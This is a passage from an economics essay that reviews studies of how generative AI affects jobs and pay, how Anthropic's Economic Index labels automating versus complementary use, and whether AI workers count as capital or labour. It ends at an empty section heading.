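Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer another way to predict which workers lose out, based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from textbooks or manuals, such as accounting rules, programming languages and the law. Tacit knowledge is what they learn by doing a job, such as how to calm an angry client or judge whether a supplier will deliver. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced workers have both.

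This would explain the pattern by age, which classifying a use of AI as automating does not. A model that drafts a contract from standard clauses does what a trainee lawyer would have done, but it gives a partner who knows the client more drafts to use.

In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. With a control for the share of graduates, the result for mid-career and senior workers holds, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant. Reliance on codified knowledge is so closely correlated with having a degree that their effects can hardly be separated in these data.

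Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how they measured codified and tacit knowledge. In the main text, they describe an index of codified knowledge based on the education a job requires and on official lists of its knowledge and activities, and an index of tacit knowledge based on experience and on-the-job training. In an appendix, they describe asking GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge, using the jobs' descriptions. The two methods could rank some jobs differently.

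The split between codified and tacit knowledge has one clear advantage as a forecast, because an economist could have used job descriptions to make the prediction in 2022, whereas nobody could have measured automating use until people were using the models. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini also do not mention AI. The scores may still reflect what the model learned from recent text about which jobs have been in trouble, so they are not quite as independent as scores from 2022 would be.

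The evidence that codified knowledge predicts losses is weaker. It comes mainly from dividing occupations into those above and below the average knowledge score, without estimating how employment varies with the score. The regression on Claude use leaves out the knowledge scores. People may delegate work to AI mostly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, in which case the two predictors are nearly the same. To check, economists would need to include both in one regression and see whether either still predicts losses among occupations with similar values of the other.

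### Studies that find lower pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find the opposite pattern, with relative pay falling in more exposed occupations but no detectable change in employment. They compare occupations in industries that depend on knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services, mainly using an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey from 2018 to 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared, median hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure has fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to one at the 10th percentile.

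Pay for new jobs has fallen further, as expected if employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. Azar and colleagues also made the same comparison, to June 2026, using data from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements. They found a relative fall of 8.7 per cent in advertised pay and 10.8 per cent in starting pay.

Losses are largest in junior positions. The same increase in exposure is associated with a fall in pay of about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones, with no clear effect on senior ones. Among junior workers, those over 40 also lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, compare workers by age and find losses only among the young. If Azar and colleagues are right, rank matters more than age, and a 45-year-old who starts a junior job in a new profession is as vulnerable as a graduate.

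Workers in exposed occupations have also become less likely to move directly from one employer to another. The annual rate of such moves has fallen by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers are no more likely to leave work for a long time. On average, an employer that pays 1 per cent less loses about 2.3 per cent more of its staff, but workers in highly exposed occupations have become less responsive to pay since 2022. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers have gained power over exposed workers, because these workers have fewer other job offers.

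Wage income can fall when workers have fewer employers to choose from, an effect the elasticity of substitution does not capture. If an office worker who adds $40 an hour to output has no other job to go to, the employer can pay $36 and keep the difference. Pay can therefore fall before AI has taken over any tasks, as long as AI has reduced the number of firms that are hiring.

The two studies disagree most directly about starting pay, which shows no relation to exposure for young recruits in ADP's records but falls steeply in Revelio's. ADP records what firms pay, whereas Revelio estimates starting pay for many positions from job titles, places and other sources. But Revelio's figures for advertised pay don't rely on these estimates, and the fall in the official survey is independent of Revelio. Azar and colleagues also study only knowledge-intensive industries and compare jobs within the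 same firm, which may reveal differences that disappear across the whole economy. Both studies show slower pay growth for exposed workers already in jobs, though the difference is small in ADP's data.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, also report lower pay and no loss of jobs. They find that after 2023 real pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly in occupations where people have been seen using Claude for at least half of the tasks than in other occupations. The loss was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not statistically significant in the best-paid quarter. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

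Their data do not support the second half of that conclusion. Their central estimate is that employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 6 per cent, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent, so jobs may have fallen as much as pay. If both central estimates were right, wage income in these occupations would be about 12 per cent lower.

The sample is also very small. Edlich and Slok could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and the exposed group contains 11, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). A slump in two or three of those 11 for other reasons could produce the whole result.

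Several economists raised related objections in a CNBC report, which 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thought the sample too small to be convincing. He added that if AI makes software cheaper to write, companies may spend the savings on other staff. Exposed workers' pay would then fall behind partly because other workers' pay had risen, and a comparison between the groups would count those raises as losses for exposed workers. Technology firms were also correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had changed pay in any industry or group, but growing evidence that it was affecting entry-level jobs. He expects more of the eventual damage in the United States to fall on pay, because workers there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net.

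In *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Monroe (2025) separates automating use from complementary use, which neither Azar and colleagues nor Edlich and Slok do. More automating use is associated with 2.3 per cent lower pay, and more complementary use with 2.5 per cent higher pay. Both differences are in the direction the distinction predicts. But well-paid professionals may have used AI as an assistant from the start because of the kind of work they do, so the link could exist even if AI had not changed anyone's pay.

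| Study | Change in jobs | Change in pay | Separates the two kinds of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | −19% for exposed workers aged 22–25 | Little difference in base pay | Yes, for jobs |
| Azar and colleagues | None detected | −4.9% overall, −10.8% for starting pay | No |
| Edlich and Slok | None detected, with wide uncertainty | −6.7% | No |
| Monroe | – | −2.3% with automating use, +2.5% with complementary use | Yes, for pay |

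Some researchers find little effect of either kind. Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found small effects in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Hampole and colleagues, cited by Azar and colleagues, also found only small effects on total employment. Small total effects can include large losses for a few people. For example, the gap among young workers barely shows in employment across the whole ADP sample.

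### How much wage income is at stake

The ADP figures put a rough limit on the wage income lost through the missing jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022. About 57 per cent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups, where employment of young workers is now 19 per cent short. Multiplying these three percentages gives a shortfall of 0.8 per cent of all jobs. Young workers earn less than average. If they earn two-thirds as much, the loss is about 0.5 per cent of wage income over three and a half years.

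The true loss is probably smaller. If education accounts for half of the gap, the loss is about a quarter of a per cent. The sample also has a larger share of exposed jobs than the country does. Some of the young people found other work, which widens the measured gap. If 50 people who would have become junior programmers take warehouse jobs instead, exposed occupations lose 50 workers and the comparison group gains 50, so the gap counts them twice. Wage income falls only by the difference between the two salaries.

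Lower pay could matter as much as missing jobs, because it would affect many more people. If one worker in ten had lost the full 4.9 per cent difference that Azar and colleagues find between low and high exposure, wage income would also be about 0.5 per cent lower. Edlich and Slok estimate an annual loss of $28 billion across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The total is about 0.2 per cent of what all US employees earn.

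None of these sums could account for much of the fall in labour's share of income to a record low. Half a per cent of wage income is about 0.3 per cent of all income, and labour's share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT appeared.

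## One general-purpose model used both ways

In the ADP payroll records, job growth for young workers was slower where people used Claude to automate work, but not where they used it to complement workers. The models are the same in both cases. A robotaxi can only drive, so one label covers the whole system, though that label may not predict drivers' income. Claude can help a lawyer rework a contract, or it can write one for a client who then hires no lawyer, so the label has to apply to each use rather than to the model. To forecast whose wage income will fall, an economist has to know in advance how people will use a model.

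### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

The labels in the payroll study come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. A Claude model sorts a random sample of about a million conversations into five types, which the researchers group under two labels (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*).

| Type | What the user does | Label |
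|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automating |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back corrections | Automating |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with the model | Complementary |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Complementary |
| Validation | Asks for comments on the user's own work | Complementary |

"Translate this document" is directive. Asking the model to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop. If the user also rewrote some of the sentences, the exchange might count as task iteration, so a small difference in behaviour can change the label.

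The label also depends on which model classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues classed 49 per cent of the August 2025 conversations as automating when they used Claude Sonnet 4, and 45 per cent when they used an older model.

Many of the conversations involve no paid work. In November 2025, 46 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat website, were for work, 19 per cent were for coursework and 35 per cent were personal. A student's question about photosynthesis counts as complementary use, although nobody's wage depends on the answer.

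Economists who attach these labels to occupations also face disagreement among sources about which tasks people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 14,000 US workers on which of their tasks they use AI for, and compared the answers with task counts from three AI companies' chat records. The correlation between any two of the four sources was at most 0.4. The classifiers that assign chats to tasks have the text but usually not the user's occupation, so they tend to choose generic tasks and may count a lawyer polishing a contract as an editor. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, though only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that include that task.

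Bick and colleagues list the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the pay study by Edlich and Slok among those that rely on such records. Random errors would usually make the link between automating use and jobs look weaker than it is. But these errors are skewed towards certain tasks, so they could bias the result in either direction.

### What the shares show, and what they hide

The index has covered Claude.ai since early 2025 and the API, through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude, since August 2025. The table gives the share of conversations with each label, and the remaining conversations fit neither.

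| Sample | Claude.ai, automating | Claude.ai, complementary | API, automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | Sharply lower |

The August figures, which Anthropic published in September 2025, are the clearest evidence that one model can be labelled both complementary and automating. Only 12 per cent of API use was complementary. Automating use outweighed complementary use for 97 per cent of tasks on the API, compared with 47 per cent on Claude.ai. The difference is mostly due to design. For example, a program that sorts invoices sends each one to Claude and files the answer without a person there to discuss it.

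The API figure may still overstate how much work firms hand over, because each record holds only one request and one reply, with no link to earlier requests. The call-centre assistant that suggests replies to human agents and a bot that answers customers itself both send a customer's question to a model and get an answer back. They would look much the same in these records, although the assistant leaves the decision to a person.

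Anthropic (2026) found in its January report, *Economic primitives*, that complementary use had again overtaken automating use on Claude.ai, by 52 to 45 per cent. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27 to 39 per cent between January and August 2025, then fallen to 32 per cent by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, encouraged people to stay involved. Part of the change may come from Anthropic's switch to a newer model for classifying the conversations, since the four-point fall in automating use is no larger than the gap between two classifiers on the August data.

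The largest change came in the March 2026 report, *Learning curves*, in which Anthropic (2026) states that automating use of the API had "decreased sharply" by February. This would be good for staff if it meant that firms had gone back to working alongside the model, but the report's main text gives no cause. It does describe how Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had come to account for a large share of the traffic. The agent splits a coding job into many small requests, and the index labels each of them separately.

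Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and goes to lunch. The agent makes 20 requests as it reads files, runs tests and revises its code. If the classifier labels half of these as iteration, because each contains an error message and a new attempt, the index records ten automating uses and ten complementary ones, even though the programmer delegated the whole job.

PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, also attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows. This is the most likely explanation, though firms may also have become a little more collaborative in how they use AI. The same report found that two workflows with little human involvement, sales outreach and automated trading, had at least doubled their share of API use in three months.

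The spread of Claude Code may also have made Claude.ai look more collaborative than it was, because some coding moved from the website to the API. For example, if 49 of every 100 chats are automating and 15 of those move to Claude Code, only 34 of the remaining 85, or 40 per cent, are automating, although nobody has changed how they work.

### One blog post, two products

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so the same kind of writing was a complementary use in chat and an automating use in Claude Code.

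Anthropic also rates each conversation's autonomy from 1 to 5, according to how many decisions the user leaves to the model. The average in Claude Code is 0.37 points higher than in chat, which for this comparison includes Cowork, a related agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they use the two products for different things.

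The use of better models in Claude Code does not explain most of the gap. Opus models, the most capable Claude models, are used in 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions and 10 per cent of chats. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models.

That does not establish that the product causes the delegation. Anthropic observed people who had chosen their own product, and someone who wants to hand over a job may open Claude Code for that reason. The gap is also modest on a 1-to-5 scale. The contrast between 13 rounds and one prompt is much more striking, but it concerns one type of output.

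Automating use does not always give the model much autonomy. When someone asks for a paragraph to be translated into French, the model does all the work but makes few decisions. Translations have some of the lowest autonomy scores in the index, yet translators are among the few workers whose jobs and relative pay have clearly suffered. A low score therefore does not mean that workers' jobs and pay are safe.

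A single session can also contain both kinds of use. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. The agent therefore complements people who know what to ask for and competes with those who used to carry out such instructions.

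### How fast a label goes out of date

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model can complete on its own in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software and with answers that a tester can check.

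A model's ability to do longer tasks does not by itself turn complementary use into automating use, because someone still has to catch the failures if the model fails half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed unaided on research tasks from its staff. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users to 79 per cent for monitoring training runs.

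An invented example shows what such rates mean for the label. A researcher who costs $50 an hour has a task that takes three hours, or $150. Working on it together with an AI model takes two hours and $5 of computing, or $105. Handing it to an agent costs $10 for the attempt and an hour to check the result, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, handing over costs on average

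$10 + $50 + (1 − p) × $150

The table uses OpenAI's success rates with these invented costs.

| Work | Success rate | Cost of handing over | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks, March | 23% | $176 | Work together |
| Research tasks, October | 46% | $141 | Work together |
| Code that serves models, October | 25% | $173 | Work together |
| Monitoring training runs, October | 79% | $92 | Hand over |

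Handing a task to the model costs less than working alone once the model's success rate passes 40 per cent, and less than working with the model once it passes 70 per cent. Between March and October, handing over a research task went from costing more than working alone to costing less, but working with the model was still cheaper. Another rise of the same size would bring the success rate to 69 per cent, just below the point where the label changes to automation. Better models would also make working together faster, which would delay the change. In the same laboratory in the same month, the model would already be automating one kind of work but not another.

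People may delegate less as they gain experience. The March 2026 report found that those who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a complete task, by 8.7 percentage points according to PPC Land, and more likely to work through it in several rounds. Anthropic had earlier suggested that experienced users would delegate more. The difference may arise because longer-term users are more technical, or because they have moved the work they delegate to Claude Code.

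Under a Utah regulator's rules, the label for one AI system would change from complement to replacement as it treats more patients. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which a Nolla Health system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

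If each review takes three minutes, the first 100 patients need five hours of a physician's time and the next 400 need 20 hours. After that, if the weekly sample is ten prescriptions, the physician spends half an hour a week however many patients the service treats, which is nine seconds per patient at 200 patients a week. The same software, doing the same task in the same state, goes from assisting a doctor to nearly replacing one.

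Anyone who read the rules on the first day could have told which stage would apply to the 50th patient and which to the 5,000th, but not when the 500th would arrive. They also couldn't have known whether those patients would otherwise have paid to see a doctor or gone untreated, which determines whether any doctor loses income.

### The same task in 124 economies

Labels from one country may be wrong in another. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a Google language model to classify 18,797 work tasks under the conditions of each of 124 economies. For each task and country, they used the model to assess whether current technology, AI or otherwise, could take over a significant part of the work at a reasonable cost. If it could, they used the model to label the technology as mainly reducing the need for workers, mainly making them more productive, or plausibly doing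 either.

The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of tasks count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 per cent in high-income countries. Applying US scores to Malawi or Nepal would therefore predict much automation that local firms have no means to carry out.

Technology would mainly replace people in a larger share of exposed tasks in poorer countries than in richer ones. Much of that technology is ordinary rule-based software, such as payroll systems. Where AI is central, it mostly replaces labour in low- and middle-income countries, while the uses that support workers are concentrated in a smaller group of mostly rich countries.

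The language model's explanations suggest some reasons. Software can check a land title in a country with a reliable digital registry, but not where the check depends on knowing people at the local land office. Software can do an engineer's calculations almost anywhere, but a person is still needed where someone has to approve the design and answer for mistakes.

For 45 to 55 per cent of exposed tasks, it was judged plausible that AI could either complement or replace labour, depending mainly on workers' skills and how managers organise the work. Even when the task, technology and country are specified, about half of exposed tasks therefore can't be classified as one or the other.

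Garg and colleagues checked their scores against firms' use of technology. In 11 of 12 countries, the country-specific scores predicted how advanced firms' technology was, for the business functions in one survey, more accurately than fixed scores did. These checks do not test whether tasks labelled "replace" later lost jobs, and a language model's labels may partly repeat what economists have already written about rich and poor countries.

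Appel and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of Claude use. After allowing for differences in the mix of tasks, people in countries with little Claude use per head were more likely to delegate complete tasks. The index of use per head equals 1 where a country's share of Claude use matches its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scores 4.6 and India 0.27. Each extra point is associated with a fall of about three percentage points in the share of use that automates tasks.

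The cost example predicts the low use of AI in low-wage countries but not the delegation. If the researcher cost $5 an hour instead of $50, doing the task alone would cost $15, working with AI would also cost $15, and handing over the best-suited task would cost about $18, so AI would save nothing. People who use it anyway in a low-wage country are probably unusual, for instance programmers with foreign clients, and Appel and colleagues suggest that early adopters may prefer to delegate. But long-standing users delegate less, which counts against that suggestion, so the reason for the delegation is still unclear.

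### Classifying deployments in advance

One solution is to label deployments instead of models. A deployment is a model used in a particular product, for one task, by one organisation, under the rules that apply there. The Utah service would have three labels in sequence, and Claude would have thousands at once. Labelling deployments helps forecasting only if economists can assign the label before people start work.

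Five things knowable beforehand should matter: the price of the AI, the cost of mistakes, how long it takes to check the result, who is liable, and how the product is designed. The next table returns to the agent that succeeds 79 per cent of the time and changes one thing in each row.

| Change | Work together | Hand over | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $105 | $92 | Hand over |
| AI costs three times as much | $115 | $112 | Hand over |
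| Checking takes 90 minutes instead of 60 | $105 | $117 | Work together |
| Checks miss one failure in ten, each costing $1,000 | $105 | $109 | Work together |
| A professional must go through the result for two hours | $105 | $142 | Work together |
| The product adds half an hour of handling to each handover | $105 | $117 | Work together |

Price matters least, and the evidence so far supports this. API customers tend to use the model most for the tasks that cost most. Appel and colleagues compared otherwise similar tasks and found that those costing 10 per cent less had only about 3 per cent more use, an estimate they call preliminary. Price would matter more where wages are low.

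Checking has a larger effect, and it can become the limit, as it has at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

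Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If people start to check samples of the output instead of reading all of it, complementary use becomes automating use without anyone deciding to make the change. Few companies have gone as far as Anthropic, so this is more a warning than a description of current practice.

How much work checking takes also depends on where a firm keeps its information. A model can read a company's entire code, but a sales strategy may rest on what account managers remember about their clients. Appel and colleagues found that more complex tasks come with much longer inputs, and concluded that access to information may limit firms more than the models' abilities do. If two firms have the same model and the same task, the one with better records can hand the task over sooner, but an outsider would have trouble telling which firm that is.

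The consequences of mistakes and the rules on liability are easier to see from outside. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Equitable Growth's summary of the survey by Bick and colleagues, reports that 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries use AI at work, against a predicted 61 per cent. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of the gap. A forecast that accounted for them would have come closer, at least until a regulator did what Utah has done.

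Product design is the most visible of the five. A use is automating if the product sends its output straight to a customer, and complementary if a doctor has to sign before anything happens. Someone could therefore have classified the clearest deployments before launch. General tools such as chat are harder to classify, because a worker can ask for comments on a draft at ten o'clock and for the whole document at eleven.

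### What stays unpredictable

In the survey, people with the same job differ widely in their use of AI. Bick and colleagues find that existing exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score, and less of the variation within them. No task has an AI adoption rate above 70 per cent among the workers who do it, and fewer than 3 per cent of tasks have a rate above half. The best predictor of whether a worker uses AI for a task is whether they already use it for something else, since people seem to learn on one task and carry the habit over to others. Knowing every feature of a deployment would therefore not be enough to predict who would take it up.

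Firms also reorganise jobs around the model. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Some companies automated from the top down, while others let staff experiment. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles, so the tasks an economist would have classified may no longer exist in the same form. These companies chose to buy Claude, so they probably reorganise more than most.

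Even a correct label would not predict whether wage income rises or falls, as with the call-centre assistant. In the cost example, working with the AI takes two paid hours instead of three. Handing the task over takes one hour for checking, plus three more in the 21 per cent of cases where the agent fails, or about 1.6 hours on average. Working with the AI therefore cuts the human work in each task by a third, and handing it over cuts it by almost half. To keep the same people busy, the firm would need 50 per cent more tasks if they work with the AI and 84 per cent more if they hand the work over. If demand grew by only 20 per cent, paid hours would fall by 20 per cent with complementary use and by 35 per cent with automating use, so the label would predict only which loss was larger.

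Such losses may already be showing up in hiring. People at the 58 companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic, where staff still direct and check the agents, output per person has risen and junior posts make up a smaller share of technical hiring. The company has been growing, so the number of junior posts may not have fallen.

The label also does not show which part of a job is left. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic worked out what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose the planning of complicated trips and keep selling tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. Both could be automating use, but by the logic of expertise, travel agents' pay would fall and property managers' pay would rise.

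The same deployment can complement one person and replace another. A model that drafts contracts, for example, may help a partner but do a trainee lawyer's work. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to records of how they used Claude. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and their chances of finding a new job. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result held after Anthropic controlled for how long people had been using Claude.ai. Respondents were more worried about others than about themselves, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year.

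## Whether an AI worker counts as capital or labour

An AI agent that drafts contracts may help a partner and replace a trainee. Economists would call it capital in both cases, because somebody owns it and it is not a person. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that this word misleads them. He thinks "labour" and "capital" mark a superficial difference, whether or not the worker is flesh and blood, and carry many unstated assumptions.

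People can learn a new job, start a company and organise themselves. Nobody can legally own them, and raising one takes about twenty years. Machines have owners, do what they were designed to do and get cheaper as factories make more of them. Byrnes imagines a system of chips, software, electricity and remotely controlled robots that could run a company, do research and learn to operate an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. Firms would own and manufacture this system as they do machines, but it could change jobs as people do.

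Byrnes wrote that no such system existed in August 2025. By METR's measure, public models can now complete 27-hour tasks half the time, but that is still a long way from running a company for years.

### What the old categories can handle

Economists can reply that their theory doesn't require capital to be simple. A model can contain several kinds of capital, each with its own elasticity of substitution. In 2001, Hanson counted intelligent computers as extra workers. Restrepo lets compute do every kind of work and still derives a wage, which is set by the cost of the compute needed to replace a person.

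*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) keeps both halves of Byrnes's description by treating an AI worker as labour in production and as capital in the distribution of income. Its model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour". Artificial labour substitutes for human labour, and both are used with physical capital. The income from artificial labour and physical capital goes to their owners, who save part of it to buy more machines.

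This reply answers Byrnes on theory but not on forecasting. An economist who classifies AI as capital is likely to borrow σ from studies of ordinary machines, most of which put it below 1, but σ for an AI worker of this kind would be far higher.

AI's ability to learn also removes the protection that new tasks give labour, an effect that a high σ does not capture. In the ten-task economy, one new task that only people could do raised labour's share from 50 per cent back to 60. If AI could learn the new task as quickly as people, the share would stay at 50.

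RAND, a US research organisation, classifies AI by how autonomous it is instead of who owns it. Its simulations for 2025 to 2045 compare a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it acts on its own. The economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the Agent World. How much of that growth reached workers would still depend on who owned the agents and how cheaply firms could make more of them.

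### Whether the price stays high

Byrnes discussed the price of AI workers in an earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. Economists hold two beliefs that have served them well. When a population grows, people find new things to do, so their work keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, makers build more factories and learn to produce it more cheaply, so its price falls. An AI worker is both a worker and a product, so the first belief implies that its work will keep its value and the second that its price will fall.

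The price of AI labour is the ceiling on human pay. Byrnes guesses, from how much calculation a human brain does, that AI able to outperform people would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run.

The price of an AI worker depends on whether demand or supply grows faster. Suppose that each year, at any given price, buyers want four times as many AI workers and makers are willing to supply twice as many. If a 1 per cent rise in price cuts the quantity demanded by 1 per cent and raises the quantity supplied by 1 per cent, the price rises by 41 per cent a year. If supply quadruples and demand doubles instead, the price falls by 29 per cent a year. The number of AI workers nearly triples every year in both cases, so a count of them would not show whether the price, and with it the ceiling on pay, was rising or falling.

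Byrnes thinks the two beliefs together imply that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year, which contradicts a third belief, that such growth does not happen. This conclusion requires AI that can do nearly everything, including building more of itself. The race between price and quantity matters well before then, for any job AI can already do.

One reader objected in the comments that there are many markets for work and the race could go differently in each, leaving some well-paid niches for people. Byrnes answered that almost all such niches would depend on appealing to human customers. If people earned money only from one another and spent it on goods made by AI, their collective wealth would run down unless they owned some capital. The objection is stronger for the next few years, when AI can do only some jobs, than for the world the post describes, where Byrnes's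 answer is more convincing.

### Thinking and muscle

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, propose different categories altogether. Producing anything takes a physical action and instructions for it. "Hardware" is whatever performs the action, whether a person's muscles or a machine. "Software" is whatever supplies the instructions, whether a person's thinking or a computer program. In its simplest form, output is

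Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

L is physical work by people, K is machines, including computers, H is human thinking, and Ψ (psi) is digital software. The two brackets are complements, since a plan is useless unless a person or machine carries it out. Within each bracket, people and machines can replace each other.

A capital–labour model describes the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. That was roughly true of a mature industrial economy, and it made capital and labour complements. Growiec and colleagues therefore consider it false comfort to say that new jobs always replaced old ones after the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over physical work, which made thinking scarcer and better paid, so the episode is no guide to what happens when machines take over the thinking.

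The calibration to US data for 1968–2019 sets the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software at 0.83. In this calibration, muscle and machines are perfect substitutes. Human thinking and digital software are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.36, because many tasks still had steps that only people could do. Full automation would turn thinking and software into substitutes.

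The table applies their formula and their income shares of 20 per cent for physical work, 40 per cent for human thinking, 24 per cent for machines and 16 per cent for digital software. For comparison, the first row groups all capital together and all labour together, with σ at 0.83.

| Change | Pay for an hour of thinking | Pay for an hour of physical work | All wage income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual split: 10% more capital | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% |
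| 10% more machines | +2.9% | −3.5% | +0.7% |
| 10% more software, people still needed | +5.9% | +1.8% | +4.5% |
| 10% more software that can do all the thinking | −1.5% | +1.9% | −0.4% |
| The same, plus 10% more machines | +1.3% | −1.7% | +0.3% |

The usual split between capital and labour has a single wage, which rises with more capital. In the hardware–software framework, the effect on wages depends on the kind of capital. More machines lower wages for physical work and raise them for cognitive work. More software raises both while it still needs people, but lowers wages for cognitive work once it does not. After full automation, the order of losses can reverse again, so whose pay falls first depends on whether programs or machines multiply faster.

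Most jobs contain both kinds of work. If thinking accounts for 90 per cent of an accountant's pay and 30 per cent of a furniture mover's, then in the fourth row the accountant's pay falls by about 1.2 per cent and the mover's rises by about 0.9 per cent.

Human thinking loses value when its elasticity of substitution with software exceeds the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software divided by hardware's share of income. Here that threshold is 0.83/0.44, or about 1.9. Yango's second threshold uses the same formula but comes to 3, because buildings and equipment in Yango's model take a smaller share of income than hardware does here and are easier to replace.

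These figures illustrate the framework but do not test it, because Growiec and colleagues chose the elasticities to reproduce average growth, the labour share and the small pay gap between physical and mental work. To divide equipment between hardware and software, they assumed that people in manual jobs use simpler machines, which they admit is not always true. When they let the content of jobs change over time, the elasticity between thinking and software changes only slightly, to 0.39.

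In the long run they expect income to shift again, from software to chips. Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so once they are plentiful, the computers that run them become the bottleneck. Wages would then stay constant despite rapid growth if AI and people were perfect substitutes, or grow more slowly than output if they were not. Either way, labour's share of income would fall towards zero, as in Restrepo's model.

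The treatment of physical work is harder to accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework for its scenarios, leaves out human physical labour. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats it as the last work to be automated. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and grasping, which people find easy, are hard for machines. In that paper's worked example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and labour keeps around half of all income between those two points.

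The disagreement is partly about how to classify a plumber's skill. Machines have long been stronger than plumbers, but customers pay for someone who can find a leak and get a hand behind the boiler. In Growiec's terms, much of that skill is software. If so, a plumber's pay is safe until programs can guide a mechanical hand, however long that takes.

### New workers and new machines

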